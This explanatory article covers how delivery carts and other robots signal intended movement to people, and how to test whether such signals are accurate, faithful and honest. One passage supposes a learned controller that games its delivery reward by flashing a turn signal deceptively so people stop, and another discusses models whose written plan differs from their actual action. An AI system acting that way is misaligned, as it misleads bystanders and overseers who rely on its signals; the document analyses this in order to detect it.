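# How robots signal their intentions to people nearby, and how to test whether the signals are true

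## What people near a robot need to know, and what makes a signal honest

Delivery carts, automated cars and humanoid factory robots share space with people who usually do not know where the robots are going. Two people who meet in a doorway use a glance or a change of pace to work out who goes first, but a robot gives such signals only if a designer builds them in. Researchers in human–robot interaction have spent years studying how a robot can show what it is about to do, through its movement or through lights, sound and speech. Whether those signals are true is a newer question. It has become more pressing because some robots now run on neural networks that generate a written plan before the robot moves, and the movement does not always match the plan.

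In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoids running the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind had not disclosed how many trials it ran or how long the task took. The success rate also covers only the sorting, and doesn't show whether a worker standing a metre away could tell which bin the robot's hand was heading for.

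Hospitals already use simpler machines in daily work. Six delivery robots in two Moscow hospitals covered more than 2,000 kilometres between March and early July, according to city government figures published in the newspaper Российская газета (*В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи*, 2026). The lift maker Schindler has refitted a Swiss hospital so that robots can carry laundry, food, equipment and waste around it (Quirke, *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*, 2026). Georgadarellis et al. (2026) concluded that robots in hospital units currently suit auxiliary and background roles best. Robots in background roles still share corridors with visitors.

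### A visitor meets a delivery robot

A robot cart is taking lunches down a hospital corridor, keeping to its right. A visitor is walking toward it, keeping to hers. The door to Ward 4 is on her side, between her and the cart. The cart will either continue past her to the lifts or turn left across her path and go through the door.

She needs to know whether the cart will turn and, if so, whether it will wait until she has passed the door. A sign that it has detected her would also help. She doesn't need to know its battery level or delivery schedule.

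She also needs to know early enough to react. Pedestrians watch for possible collisions over roughly the next 4.5 metres. If she walks at 1.3 metres per second and the cart rolls towards her at 0.7, they close that gap in a little over two seconds. Stopping or stepping aside takes up part of that time, so a signal that starts when the wheels are already turning is almost useless.

A visitor can't rely on experience either. In *Evaluation of passing distance for social robots*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt say such casual encounters are difficult because non-experts have no model of how to interact with a robot. They had ten people meet a robot in a corridor and varied how it passed. People were less comfortable when it came very close, but they also thought it unnecessary for the robot to keep very far away. The sample was small, and a person who feels comfortable may still not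 know where the robot is going.

### Two kinds of controller

What the cart does next depends on its controller, the software that turns sensor readings into wheel movements.

One kind, a planner, works from a goal that someone has given it explicitly, such as the position of the Ward 4 door on a map. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, describe the usual arrangement. A global planner picks a series of waypoints through the building as if nothing in it moved. A local planner then steers to the next waypoint while avoiding whatever does move. Among people, the robot searches for the path τ that makes this sum as small as possible:

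c(τ) + λ · s(τ, τ′)

The term c is the robot's own cost, such as the time to the goal or the roughness of the ride. The term s is a social cost, such as for crowding someone's personal space, and λ is its weight. The symbol τ′ is the robot's forecast of where everyone else will walk. The search allows only paths that start where the robot is, end at its goal and avoid walls and people.

The forecast is the weak part. The cart has no information about where the visitor is going, and she doesn't know where it is going, so the planner has to keep predicting her path and replanning. When a prediction is wrong, the robot's movement surprises the person, who then reacts in a way the planner did not predict, and the two end up sidestepping back and forth. Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that this happens often enough to have a name, the "reciprocal dance".

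A robot's intention is what it will do next if nothing interrupts it. In a robot with a planner, this is the chosen goal, which an engineer can read in the log. But the goal doesn't fully specify what the robot will do. For example, a cart with the goal "Ward 4" might cut in front of a visitor or let her pass. The local planner determines which, and the result may change as she moves.

The other kind of controller has no specific place where its goal can be looked up. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that learns from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "take the lunches to Ward 4", into movements. Some VLAs write a plan first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that write a description of the scene, a justification for the move and a short command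 such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". The network then produces a series of waypoints, each with a forward distance, a sideways distance and a heading. For the cart, the text might be "one person ahead, ward door on the left, yield and then turn left".

Foutter and colleagues write the process as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

The network writes a text based on a camera image, then picks an action based on both the text and the image. Since the image also affects the action directly, the network can write "turn left" but drive straight on because of something in the image. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

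A VLA's intention is best defined as the course its actions will take if nothing interrupts it. The instruction is a weaker candidate because it expresses the hospital's intention, and the network may not follow it. The written plan may or may not drive the wheels. The waypoints come closest to a commitment, but they cover a limited stretch, and the network replaces them as new images come in. The dependable way to find out what course the robot will take is to let the network run, in a corridor or a simulator, and watch. This gives a tester observable behaviour to compare with a signal. It also makes intention a forecast of behaviour, whereas in a planner it was an entry in a log. If the network acts differently on different runs from the same image, the correct forecast may be a probability, such as "left, eight times in ten", which is hard to show with a lamp.

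A robot can use more than one model. According to Gasgoo, in the Mercedes-Benz trial one model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. A status light driven by the workflow model could correctly show which step the robot had reached without warning a worker where the arm was about to move.

### Legible and predictable movement

Even without a lamp, the cart's movement gives people some information about what it intends to do. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish legible movement from predictable movement. Movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

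They use handwriting as a comparison. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read it. In a diary they scrawl, which is hard to read but predictable, because a friend who opened the diary would expect it.

The distinction matters here because the lifts and the ward door are both ahead. With only one place to go, any sensible path would give the goal away. If the cart keeps to its lane and turns at the last moment, it does what a nurse who knows the lunch round expects, but to the visitor it seems to be heading for the lifts until it turns. Edging left several metres early would tell the visitor much more, but it would look odd to the nurse. It would also put the cart in the visitor's half of the corridor sooner, which she may not like. A designer therefore has to consider who is watching. *But where are you going*, a synthesis of studies with people who work alongside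 robots, notes that most research on robot motion has used laboratories or public spaces, and that other factors may dominate in industry.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found in experiments that the two properties can contradict each other. The 2014 paper by Dragan and Srinivasa found that a robot often has to be a little unpredictable to convey its goal, but past a certain point the exaggeration confuses people and makes them less sure what it is doing. They tested a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human. The paper's running example is clearing a table, so the result may not apply to a cart in a corridor. The mathematics of legible movement, which relies on a model of how the observer guesses, would carry over more easily than the numbers.

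The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers and found authors using "transparency", "explainability", "predictability" and several other words for overlapping ideas.

### From controller to belief, and where the chain breaks

The controller determines what the cart will do. A signal conveys part of this to the visitor in the corridor, who forms a belief from it. The signal may be the cart's movement itself or an explicit signal. An explicit signal is a light, projection, sound, gesture or phrase whose only purpose is to inform people. For example, the hospital might fit an amber light strip to the cart's left side, meant to flash when the cart is about to turn left.

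A fault between the controller and the light strip can make a signal false. A visitor can also misread a true signal. Wallkötter and colleagues warn in their review that giving a robot communicative behaviours does not guarantee that people will understand its actions. For example, drivers know an amber flash as a turn indicator, but a pedestrian might take it for an invitation to go ahead.

| | She reads the flash as "I am about to turn" | She reads the flash as "go ahead" |
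|---|---|---|
| **The strip flashes and the cart turns left** | She waits, and the cart crosses in front of her | She walks into the cart's path |
| **The strip flashes and the cart goes straight on** | She waits for a turn that never comes | She walks on and passes safely, by luck |

The bottom right-hand case should worry an assessor, because a false signal and a misreading have cancelled out, and a trial that counted only collisions and near misses would record a success. The table also somewhat understates the harm false signals can do. A flash with no turn delays her by only a few seconds, but if the strip stays dark and the robot then turns, she could end up with a bruised shin.

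Misreadings and false signals need different tests. To find misreadings, testers have to show people the signal and ask what they think will happen. Finding false signals requires comparing the signal with what the cart then does, over many runs. Volunteers can all agree on what an amber flash means even when the light strip is following a route that the planner dropped three seconds ago.

People can also misread a robot's movement. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt proposed corridor rules under which a robot moves to its right when it enters a person's social space, to show that it has detected them. It then keeps as far right as the hallway allows and returns to its normal course only after the person has passed. The visitor could easily take the early shift to mean that the cart is carrying on to the lifts. Her mistake is harmless as long as the cart waits for her to pass before changing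 course. If it breaks that rule and turns in front of her, it has still signalled truthfully that it detected her, but she has mistaken that for a signal about where it was going.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and honesty

Judging a signal as true or false is enough for an amber strip but too coarse for a robot that gives reasons. Suppose the cart also has a screen that reads "Stopping for a person ahead".

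The report is accurate if the cart stops and there is a person ahead. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. A report can be accurate without being faithful. For example, this cart might stop at every fire door, whether or not a person is there, and the network might have learned to write a plausible sentence whenever the cart stops. The screen would then be right about the stop and the person, but the word "for" would wrongly imply that the person caused the stop.

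The test of a stated reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree blocking a car's lane. A VLA whose stated reason for changing lanes is the tree should stay in its lane once the tree is removed from the image. The same test for the cart is to remove the visitor and see whether it still stops. Foutter and colleagues also describe a test that replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the written plan, after which a faithful model has to turn right.

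A report can also be faithful but inaccurate. Suppose the cart's cameras miss the visitor, the network writes "corridor clear", and the cart keeps up its speed because of that report. The report is false, but it correctly shows why the cart didn't slow down, which would be useful to an engineer afterwards.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which is reasoning that improves performance. If a model drives better when it writes a plan, that doesn't show that the plan is its reason for acting. They argue that a faithful model's text must be consistent from scene to justification to command to movement, but that a model could pass all of these checks and still compute its action in some other way.

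A signal is honest if nobody designed it, and no controller selected it, to make someone believe something untrue. A burnt-out light strip is inaccurate but not dishonest. Suppose, though, that a cart has animated eyes that turn towards anyone nearby, whether or not its sensors have detected them. The eyes are dishonest even though they make no explicit statement, because someone built them to make visitors believe the cart has detected them.

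In their position paper *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) note that people easily credit robots with thoughts and intentions, which can lead them to overestimate what a robot can do. They argue that designers should aim for "justified trust", meaning confidence in a robot whose abilities match what people expect of it and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. They are wary of explanations from language models, which can be convincing even when they are wrong or don't reflect the model's internal reasoning. The paper offers no measurements.

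A faulty signal can also become a deceptive one over time. If visitors misread the amber strip and nobody at the hospital knows, the signal is faulty, but if the staff find out and keep the strip because startled visitors clear the corridor faster, they are choosing to mislead people. Faults and deceptions are harder to tell apart when the robot's controller is learned. A network rewarded in training for quick deliveries might come to flash the strip whenever someone is in the way, because people stop when it flashes. No engineer would have asked for this and it wouldn't appear in the code, so an assessor could find it only by comparing when the strip flashes with when the cart turns.

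## Deciding which part of the intention to communicate

The cart in the hospital corridor could truthfully signal to the visitor that its final destination is Ward 4, that it will turn left next, that it will keep to her left until then, or that it is working normally. She has about two seconds and will probably take in at most one of these messages, so the designer has to choose the message before choosing the lamp or the loudspeaker. A robot that helps a person with a task could also signal its estimate of what that person wants.

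*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers and counts 172 separate messages from robots to people. A little over half were about future movement. The others called for attention, reported the robot's state or asked the person to do something, such as open a door. Of the 172 messages, 94 were meant for people supervising a robot and only 23 for bystanders like the visitor. A supervisor has good reason to want to know the robot's state, but a bystander mainly needs to know where the robot will move, and often needs a signal that makes her look up first.

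*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) gives a service robot five messages, including idle, turn and error. "Turn" is useful to a visitor, while "error" is mostly for whoever has to fix the robot. For robots that touch people's bodies, *CoRI* (2025) adds instructions for what the person should do. A robot in a corridor can usually leave that decision to the person.

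### Five ways to drive down a hallway

Research on legible movement has mostly assumed that a robot should reveal its destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested whether this is right for a hallway, using one built from room dividers at the University of Michigan, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. The 45 participants, whose average age was 22, each walked back and forth putting coloured stickers on an easel at either end, as if inspecting a factory. A wheeled robot drove the other way at up to 0.33 metres per second, so the two met head-on at every crossing. Each participant did five trials of six crossings, with a different controller each time and in a balanced order.

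All five controllers used the same planner, and four of them added a reward for revealing movement (the next section gives the formula). They differed in what the movement was meant to reveal:

- The destination controller made clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller showed a passing side, left or right, that the software had picked at random beforehand.
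- The adaptive-side controller predicted which side the person would take and showed the other one.
- Social Momentum, an earlier method, treats the person and the robot as a pair rotating around each other. The direction of rotation gives the passing side, and the controller exaggerates whichever side is already emerging.
- The baseline had no legibility term and simply avoided collisions.

The researchers measured how abruptly people changed speed and how much they turned unnecessarily. After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence, their own discomfort and workload, and how likely the robot was to bump into them. They also reported whether they could tell, quickly and accurately, "where the robot wants to go".

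Goyal and colleagues later added a measure called conflict-resolution time, which they computed from the recorded paths. At each instant, they projected the person and the robot forward at their current velocities and calculated how close the two would come. In a head-on approach, that distance starts near zero and grows when either one moves aside. The conflict counts as resolved from the first moment after which the predicted distance stays at 0.8 metres or more. Conflict-resolution time is the time in seconds from that moment to the actual closest approach, so a larger number means an earlier resolution. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

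| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Baseline | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Participants walked at about 1.1 metres per second. At that pace, they and the robot still had more than two metres to close when Social Momentum made clear which side the robot would pass on. With the baseline they had about 40 centimetres, and with the destination controller about 12. The difference between the baseline and the destination controller is within the noise, but both were clearly worse than any controller that signalled a passing side.

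People also changed speed less abruptly with the three passing-side controllers than with the baseline or the destination controller. The amount of unnecessary turning didn't differ. The fixed-side controller resolved conflicts as early as the adaptive one, but participants rated it less competent and more uncomfortable to be around. One complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Committing early to a side seems to help people get past the robot, but they like it better when it also responds to their movements.

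### Why the destination was no help

In a hallway with two ends, anyone who sees the robot leave one end knows it is going to the other, whatever controller it has. Legible and predictable movement are therefore the same here, and the path that best reveals the robot's destination is the efficient one straight down the hallway. But the visitor is standing on that path, and she still doesn't know which side the robot will pass her on.

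The reward may even have done harm. Moving aside for a person slightly weakens the evidence that the robot is heading for the far end, so the reward favored staying on course. The destination controller did the smallest share of the avoidance, significantly less than the baseline, and participants said it "ignored my location".

This result is about hallways without side doors. At Ward 4 the robot's destination does matter, but even there the visitor can learn what she needs from "turning left" without knowing where Ward 4 is.

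Goyal and colleagues checked whether the passing-side controllers could have done well just by following the local habit of keeping to one side. The habit existed, since people and robots passed on the same side in 69% of encounters. But the destination controller followed it most often (81%) and performed worst, while the fixed-side controller followed it in only 51% of encounters and still beat the baseline.

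Conflict-resolution time may not measure understanding, because a robot that swerves early increases the predicted clearance even if the person has understood nothing. It is somewhat reassuring that people still did about three quarters of the avoidance with Social Momentum. But Goyal and colleagues accept that it is difficult to separate showing which side the robot will pass on from getting out of the way. They also chose the measure after the experiment, when the questionnaire had failed to find a difference, so another group should repeat the result with the measure fixed in advance.

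The questionnaire item probably failed because of its wording. In Dragan and colleagues' original test of legibility, people watched the first part of an arm movement and guessed the goal. Asking "where the robot wants to go" makes sense when an arm is reaching for one of two bottles. In the hallway, the answer was always "the other end", and participants had repeatedly watched the robot go there. Goyal and colleagues also point out that people in the older tests only watched, while these participants had to judge the robot while also walking. An item about which side the robot would pass on might have shown a difference between the controllers.

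### Walkers who were not paying attention

In a second study, the Michigan group distracted another 45 people by having them listen to a spoken passage through earbuds and answer comprehension questions on a phone while walking the same hallway. Each person met three of the controllers: Social Momentum, adaptive side and the baseline. The researchers reused the first group's data for comparison. The distraction worked, in that people reported about twice the mental demand and slowed from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second.

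Walkers' ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly, but their movement did. Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 with the baseline. Walkers also changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the baseline, and the difference was larger at faster walking speeds.

All three times are longer than for comparable attentive walkers. Slower walking lengthens the times a little, and the robot did more of the avoiding in this group, so the longer times are not evidence that a phone helps people read robots. The relevant comparison is between controllers, which ranked in the same order as before. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible movement would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence of that.

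They suggest that distracted walkers respond to movement at the edge of their vision without forming much of an opinion about it. Whatever the reason, a hospital that relied on satisfaction forms would have seen no difference between these controllers. The results may not carry over to hospitals, because the robot was slow and met one person at a time, and the participants were mostly young and fairly familiar with robotics.

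### Showing a belief about what the user wants

Some robots have no goal of their own to communicate. In shared autonomy, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick while software predicts what they are reaching for and helps them reach it. The software keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it with every push of the stick. These probabilities are the robot's belief, and the user can't see them.

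Suppose the user wants a tissue and there is a cup just beside it. If the robot arm helps by taking the shortest path, it moves towards both objects, and the user can't tell which one it is aiming for. They then keep steering unnecessarily if the arm has guessed right, and find out late if it has guessed wrong.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the helping movement itself reveal the guess. For each possible robot movement a, their controller computes

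L(a) = log π(a | θ*) − log π(a | θ′)

π(a | θ) is the probability that a user who wanted goal θ would make movement a, θ* is the robot's best guess at the goal, and θ′ is whichever other goal fits the movement best. L(a) is zero for a movement that would suit the tissue and the cup equally well, and high for one that only makes sense for the tissue. The controller picks the movement with the highest total of λ · L(a) and closeness to the guessed goal, where λ is the weight given to clarity.

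Confidence shows in how much control the robot takes. The arm's movement is a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's, and the user's weight is

β = 0.6 − 0.4 · α · γ

The term α rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's confidence goes from 60% to 100%, and γ rises from 0 to 1 as the arm nears the goal. The user's input therefore has a weight of 0.6 when the robot is unsure, which falls to 0.2 when the robot is certain and the arm is close to the goal. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over.

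In a simulation with 20 people and two goals very close together, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people felt understood in 38% of trials and named the inferred goal in 54%, barely better than chance. Both figures were 96% with a medium setting of λ and 99% with a high setting. Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance cut their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from about 10 seconds to 11. They also rated the legible assistance much more intuitive.

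In the simulation, people found the high-clarity setting more intuitive than the medium one but rated the collaboration no better, and some called the robot too assertive.

The study is good evidence that movement can show which goal the robot has inferred. It is much weaker evidence that movement can show how confident the robot is, because the rule for sharing control was the same in every condition and nobody asked participants how sure they thought the robot was. The signal is also ambiguous, because β depends on both confidence and distance. An arm that is 80% sure and right beside the goal takes as much control as one that is certain and nearly halfway across the workspace. Liu and colleagues didn't test a robot that is confident and wrong, which they say could be harder for a user to override.

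A screen can show confidence more directly. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of a robot arm while a tablet or a voice gave either the robot's top guess at the user's goal or several candidate goals with confidence scores. Any feedback made the robot's guess match that goal more of the time and change less often. The scores brought no consistent further improvement. For putting groceries on two shelves, 52% of participants liked the screen with scores best. For sorting recycling on a cluttered table, 48% preferred a single box around the top guess and only 16% preferred the scores. Hardly anyone liked hearing percentages read out while steering the arm.

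Showing a wrong guess doesn't guarantee that the user will correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put shapes into holes. People tended to withhold needed corrections from a robot that usually failed and to make needless corrections to one that usually succeeded.

### When a cooperative robot does better by keeping quiet

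Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) argue in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a robot working with a person towards the same goal sometimes does best to reveal nothing about its internal state.

In this model, the robot and the person play a game with one shared reward, which both know. The robot has a fixed type, such as "capable" or "confused", that only it knows. The person knows how common each type is and learns more only by watching the robot work. Both act at the same time, and the model assumes that the person acts rationally.

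Their example takes place on a line. A block at position 0 is worth 1 point and a block at position 2 is worth 2. The person and the robot start together at 0.6 and have five moves. The person can shift them by 0.2 either way, or not at all. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only move left, towards the nearer block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

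If the person and the robot both head left, they are certain to earn 1 point. Heading right throughout earns 2 points with a capable robot and nothing with a confused one, an average of 0.4. A capable robot could move right to show that it is capable, but a person who learns gradually won't be convinced in time. Both types of robot therefore do best by going left, so the person can't tell them apart. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that the two types behave alike more often when the task is short or the person learns slowly. With very few moves, this can happen even with an ideal learner.

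In later tests with people, 30 online participants shared control of a simulated car, and 13 others built block towers with a real robot arm. Both groups scored higher with the robot that withheld its type than with the one that revealed it, and neither clearly preferred one robot over the other. The tower builders identified the robot's type 48% of the time when it withheld the information and 75% when it revealed it.

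The argument for silence can be reconciled with the classical result, restated in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026), that when decision makers share a goal, sharing more information harms none of them. That theorem concerns the information itself, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' robot can reveal its type only by using up moves. If a lamp showed "capable" or "confused" before the first move, the pair could go for the far block whenever that was possible, and the average score would rise from 1 to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The argument is therefore against using task movement to send a message that an explicit signal could convey more easily. A lamp would have some drawbacks too, as did reading percentages aloud to people.

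The tower experiment also supports hiding only a robot's abilities, not its next move. Players gained points for choosing the same block as the robot and lost points for choosing a different one. The robot that hid its type picked the same block whichever type it was, and Sagheb and colleagues think this may have made it easier to anticipate. Players knew less about its abilities, but they may have been better able to predict its next move, which they needed to do to score.

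Little of this applies to the visitor, who doesn't share the cart's goal or know how often carts turn at Ward 4. A nurse who works with the same cart every day is closer to the model, but she is playing a long game, which favours openness. Withholding information can also leave a person with a false belief. In the example on the line, a person who has worked with a capable robot ends up certain that it is confused, and may ask too little of it next time.

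### Choosing the message

1. List the people who will be near the robot and the decision each of them faces. The visitor has to decide whether to keep walking. A porter who finds the cart standing still has to decide whether to call a technician.
2. For each decision, write down what the robot might do that would change it, and drop anything that is the same in every case. In a plain corridor this removes the destination and leaves the passing side. Near the ward door it leaves the turn, and whether the cart will wait.
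3. Find out when the controller settles that point and whether it can still change afterwards. A passing side that adapts to the person needs a signal that changes with it.
4. Send the single most useful message first. Add confidence or alternatives only for someone who can act on them and has time to look.
5. Try the message on people who are busy with something else and record how they move. Then ask about the message itself: "Which side was it going to pass you on?" will find out more than "Was the robot clear?"

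## Planning movement that reveals the goal

If a cart's destination is worth communicating, the cheapest signal may be its path, since the cart can edge left early without any extra hardware. To decide how far left to go and how soon, a planner needs an observer model, a mathematical estimate of what a person watching believes about the robot's goal. Most later work starts from the model that Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2013.

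### An observer who expects efficiency

In the model, people expect a robot to move efficiently. Psychologists have found a similar expectation in infants, who show surprise when an action makes no sense for its apparent goal. An observer who expects efficiency watches a hand move and works out which goal the movement would serve best.

Dragan and Srinivasa turn this into a formula. Suppose the robot has left its start S and reached a point Q. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each possible goal G:

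P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) · P(G)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the planner scales the results so that they add up to one. P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave G before the robot moved. P(S→Q | G) is the chance of seeing this movement from a robot whose goal is G. To find it, the planner weights every possible path from S to G by how likely the observer thinks the robot is to take it, then calculates the share of the total weight that belongs to paths beginning with S→Q.

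This requires a likelihood for every path. The observer expects the cheapest path but wouldn't be amazed by a slightly longer one, so the likelihood falls exponentially as the cost C rises:

P(path) ∝ exp(−k · C(path))

The number k is the rationality factor. The higher k is, the more an observer infers from small inefficiencies in the robot's movement. The original papers leave k out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

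There are usually too many ways of finishing the journey from Q to add up, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum using only the cheapest one. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the formula becomes

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−k · [C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) · P(G)

The term in square brackets is the waste, which measures how much less efficient this route to G is than the best path. The more wasteful the movement would be for a goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

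### Two goals and two paths

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and there are two possible goals, L at (−1, 4) and R at (1, 4). The robot is going to R. The cost is path length, the goals have equal priors, and k is 5.

Both goals are 4.12 from the start, and the distance already travelled is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind. These terms cancel, leaving only the distances still to go, d_L and d_R:

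P(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (d_L − d_R)))

The midpoint of the straight path to R is (0.5, 2). A wider path goes to (1, 2), then straight up to R.

| Robot's position | Distance left to R | Distance left to L | P(R) with k = 5 | P(R) with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), on the straight path | 2.06 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| (1, 2), on the wider path | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The wider path is 4.24 units long, 2.7% longer than the straight one. That detour cuts the attentive observer's remaining doubt from 10% to under 2%. The less attentive observer, with k = 1, still has 30% doubt at (1, 2).

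The observer's prior expectations also matter. Someone who initially thinks L is four times as likely as R would assign R a probability of only 0.69 at (0.5, 2), but 0.94 at (1, 2). Similarly, a nurse who knows that carts nearly always go to the lifts would need clearer motion to recognise that one is about to turn in at the ward.

Halving all the distances in the example would make the observer as unsure as lowering k to 2.5 would. Dragan and Srinivasa note that a robot therefore has to exaggerate more when it reaches for something close by.

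### From a belief to a path

To compare whole paths, the planner averages the probability of the true goal G* over the movement and gives the early part more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the movement, so the weight f(t) falls steadily to zero at the end. In the example, with k = 5 and constant speed, the straight path scores 0.74 and the wider one scores 0.82. Much of the difference arises early. A quarter of the way along, the observer assigns R a probability of 0.69 on the straight path and 0.81 on the wider one.

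The planner starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly shifts its points slightly in whatever direction raises the score. This bends the path away from the wrong goal, especially when the goals are close together, even though nobody programmes the planner to exaggerate. Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea in their hallway, mostly to show which side the robot would pass on rather than which goal it was heading for.

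Exaggerated movement can conflict with other things people expect. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to the scene, their planner moved the path closer to it than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. If the obstacle is a person, the planner needs to keep a minimum distance, even when a closer path would make the goal clearer.

### What people made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Each took a direct path in some videos and an exaggerated one in others. The researchers slowed the videos down and cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't guess the goal from the eyes.

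Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The direct path scored 0.8 points higher on average than the exaggerated one. The other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned 2.5.

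These results support the theory, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure. Exaggeration helped less with the human than with the dot or HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa think people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

HERB caused a different problem, because people found its exaggerated path at least as natural as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person expected it to swing wide so that its big hand wouldn't knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The model needs a cost function that captures what people expect, and no single cost function did that for HERB.

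Working beside a robot is also harder than watching one on video. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) studied physical collaboration in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* and found that legible movement made the work more fluent than predictable movement did. Movement planned only to reach the goal without collisions could disrupt coordination and make the task less efficient.

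### Exaggeration that looks odd

A robot going to R by way of (3, 2) would travel 56% further than necessary. According to the formula, an observer with k = 5 would be 99.97% sure that the goal was R when the robot reached that point, but a real person might reasonably think the robot was broken.

The error arises because the distance already travelled is the same for both goals and cancels out, so a detour counts against neither. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, when the cost uses squared speed, the legibility score in a two-goal case like this one keeps rising however far the path swings out.

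Dragan and Srinivasa's solution, first published in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), is a "trust region", which lets the planner look for the most legible path only among those whose cost stays below a fixed limit. To find a good limit, they made seven versions of the dot's path. One was the efficient path, and the other six had limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people, showed each person one version, and got 297 usable answers.

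Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at 320, but it didn't fall significantly. Looking at individual answers, they found that people watching the widest path either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the middle of the movement may have confused them.

In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with the limit of 40 than with 320. Those who saw the widest path were also much more likely to believe that the dot was going to neither object, a possibility the model does not include. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the limit keeps the planner away from paths where the model fails but does not correct the model.

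A different measure of waste reduces the problem. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) work with plans made of separate steps, such as picking up a box and carrying it to a room. For each goal, they divide the length of the shortest plan by the length of the shortest plan that includes everything the robot has done so far. If the goal needed 8 steps at the start and would now take 10, counting those already taken, the result is 0.8.

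Since the second cost includes the detour, a large detour lowers the figure for every goal and brings the goals closer together. In the example with L and R, the gap between the two goals is 0.10 at (0.5, 2), 0.16 at (1, 2) and 0.13 at (3, 2), so the observer would learn less from the large detour at (3, 2) than from the modest one at (1, 2). On standard planning problems, Persiani and Hellström still needed an extra term to balance legibility against efficiency, and plans could be made more legible on some problems than on others.

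### What the observer can see

The formula so far uses positions on a map, as if the observer were looking down from the ceiling. If she instead stands at (6, 4), level with the two goals and looking along the line between them, R is directly in front of L, so she can't easily tell which one the robot is going to. The swing from (0.5, 2) to (1, 2) mostly brings the robot closer to her, so it hardly looks like a change of direction.

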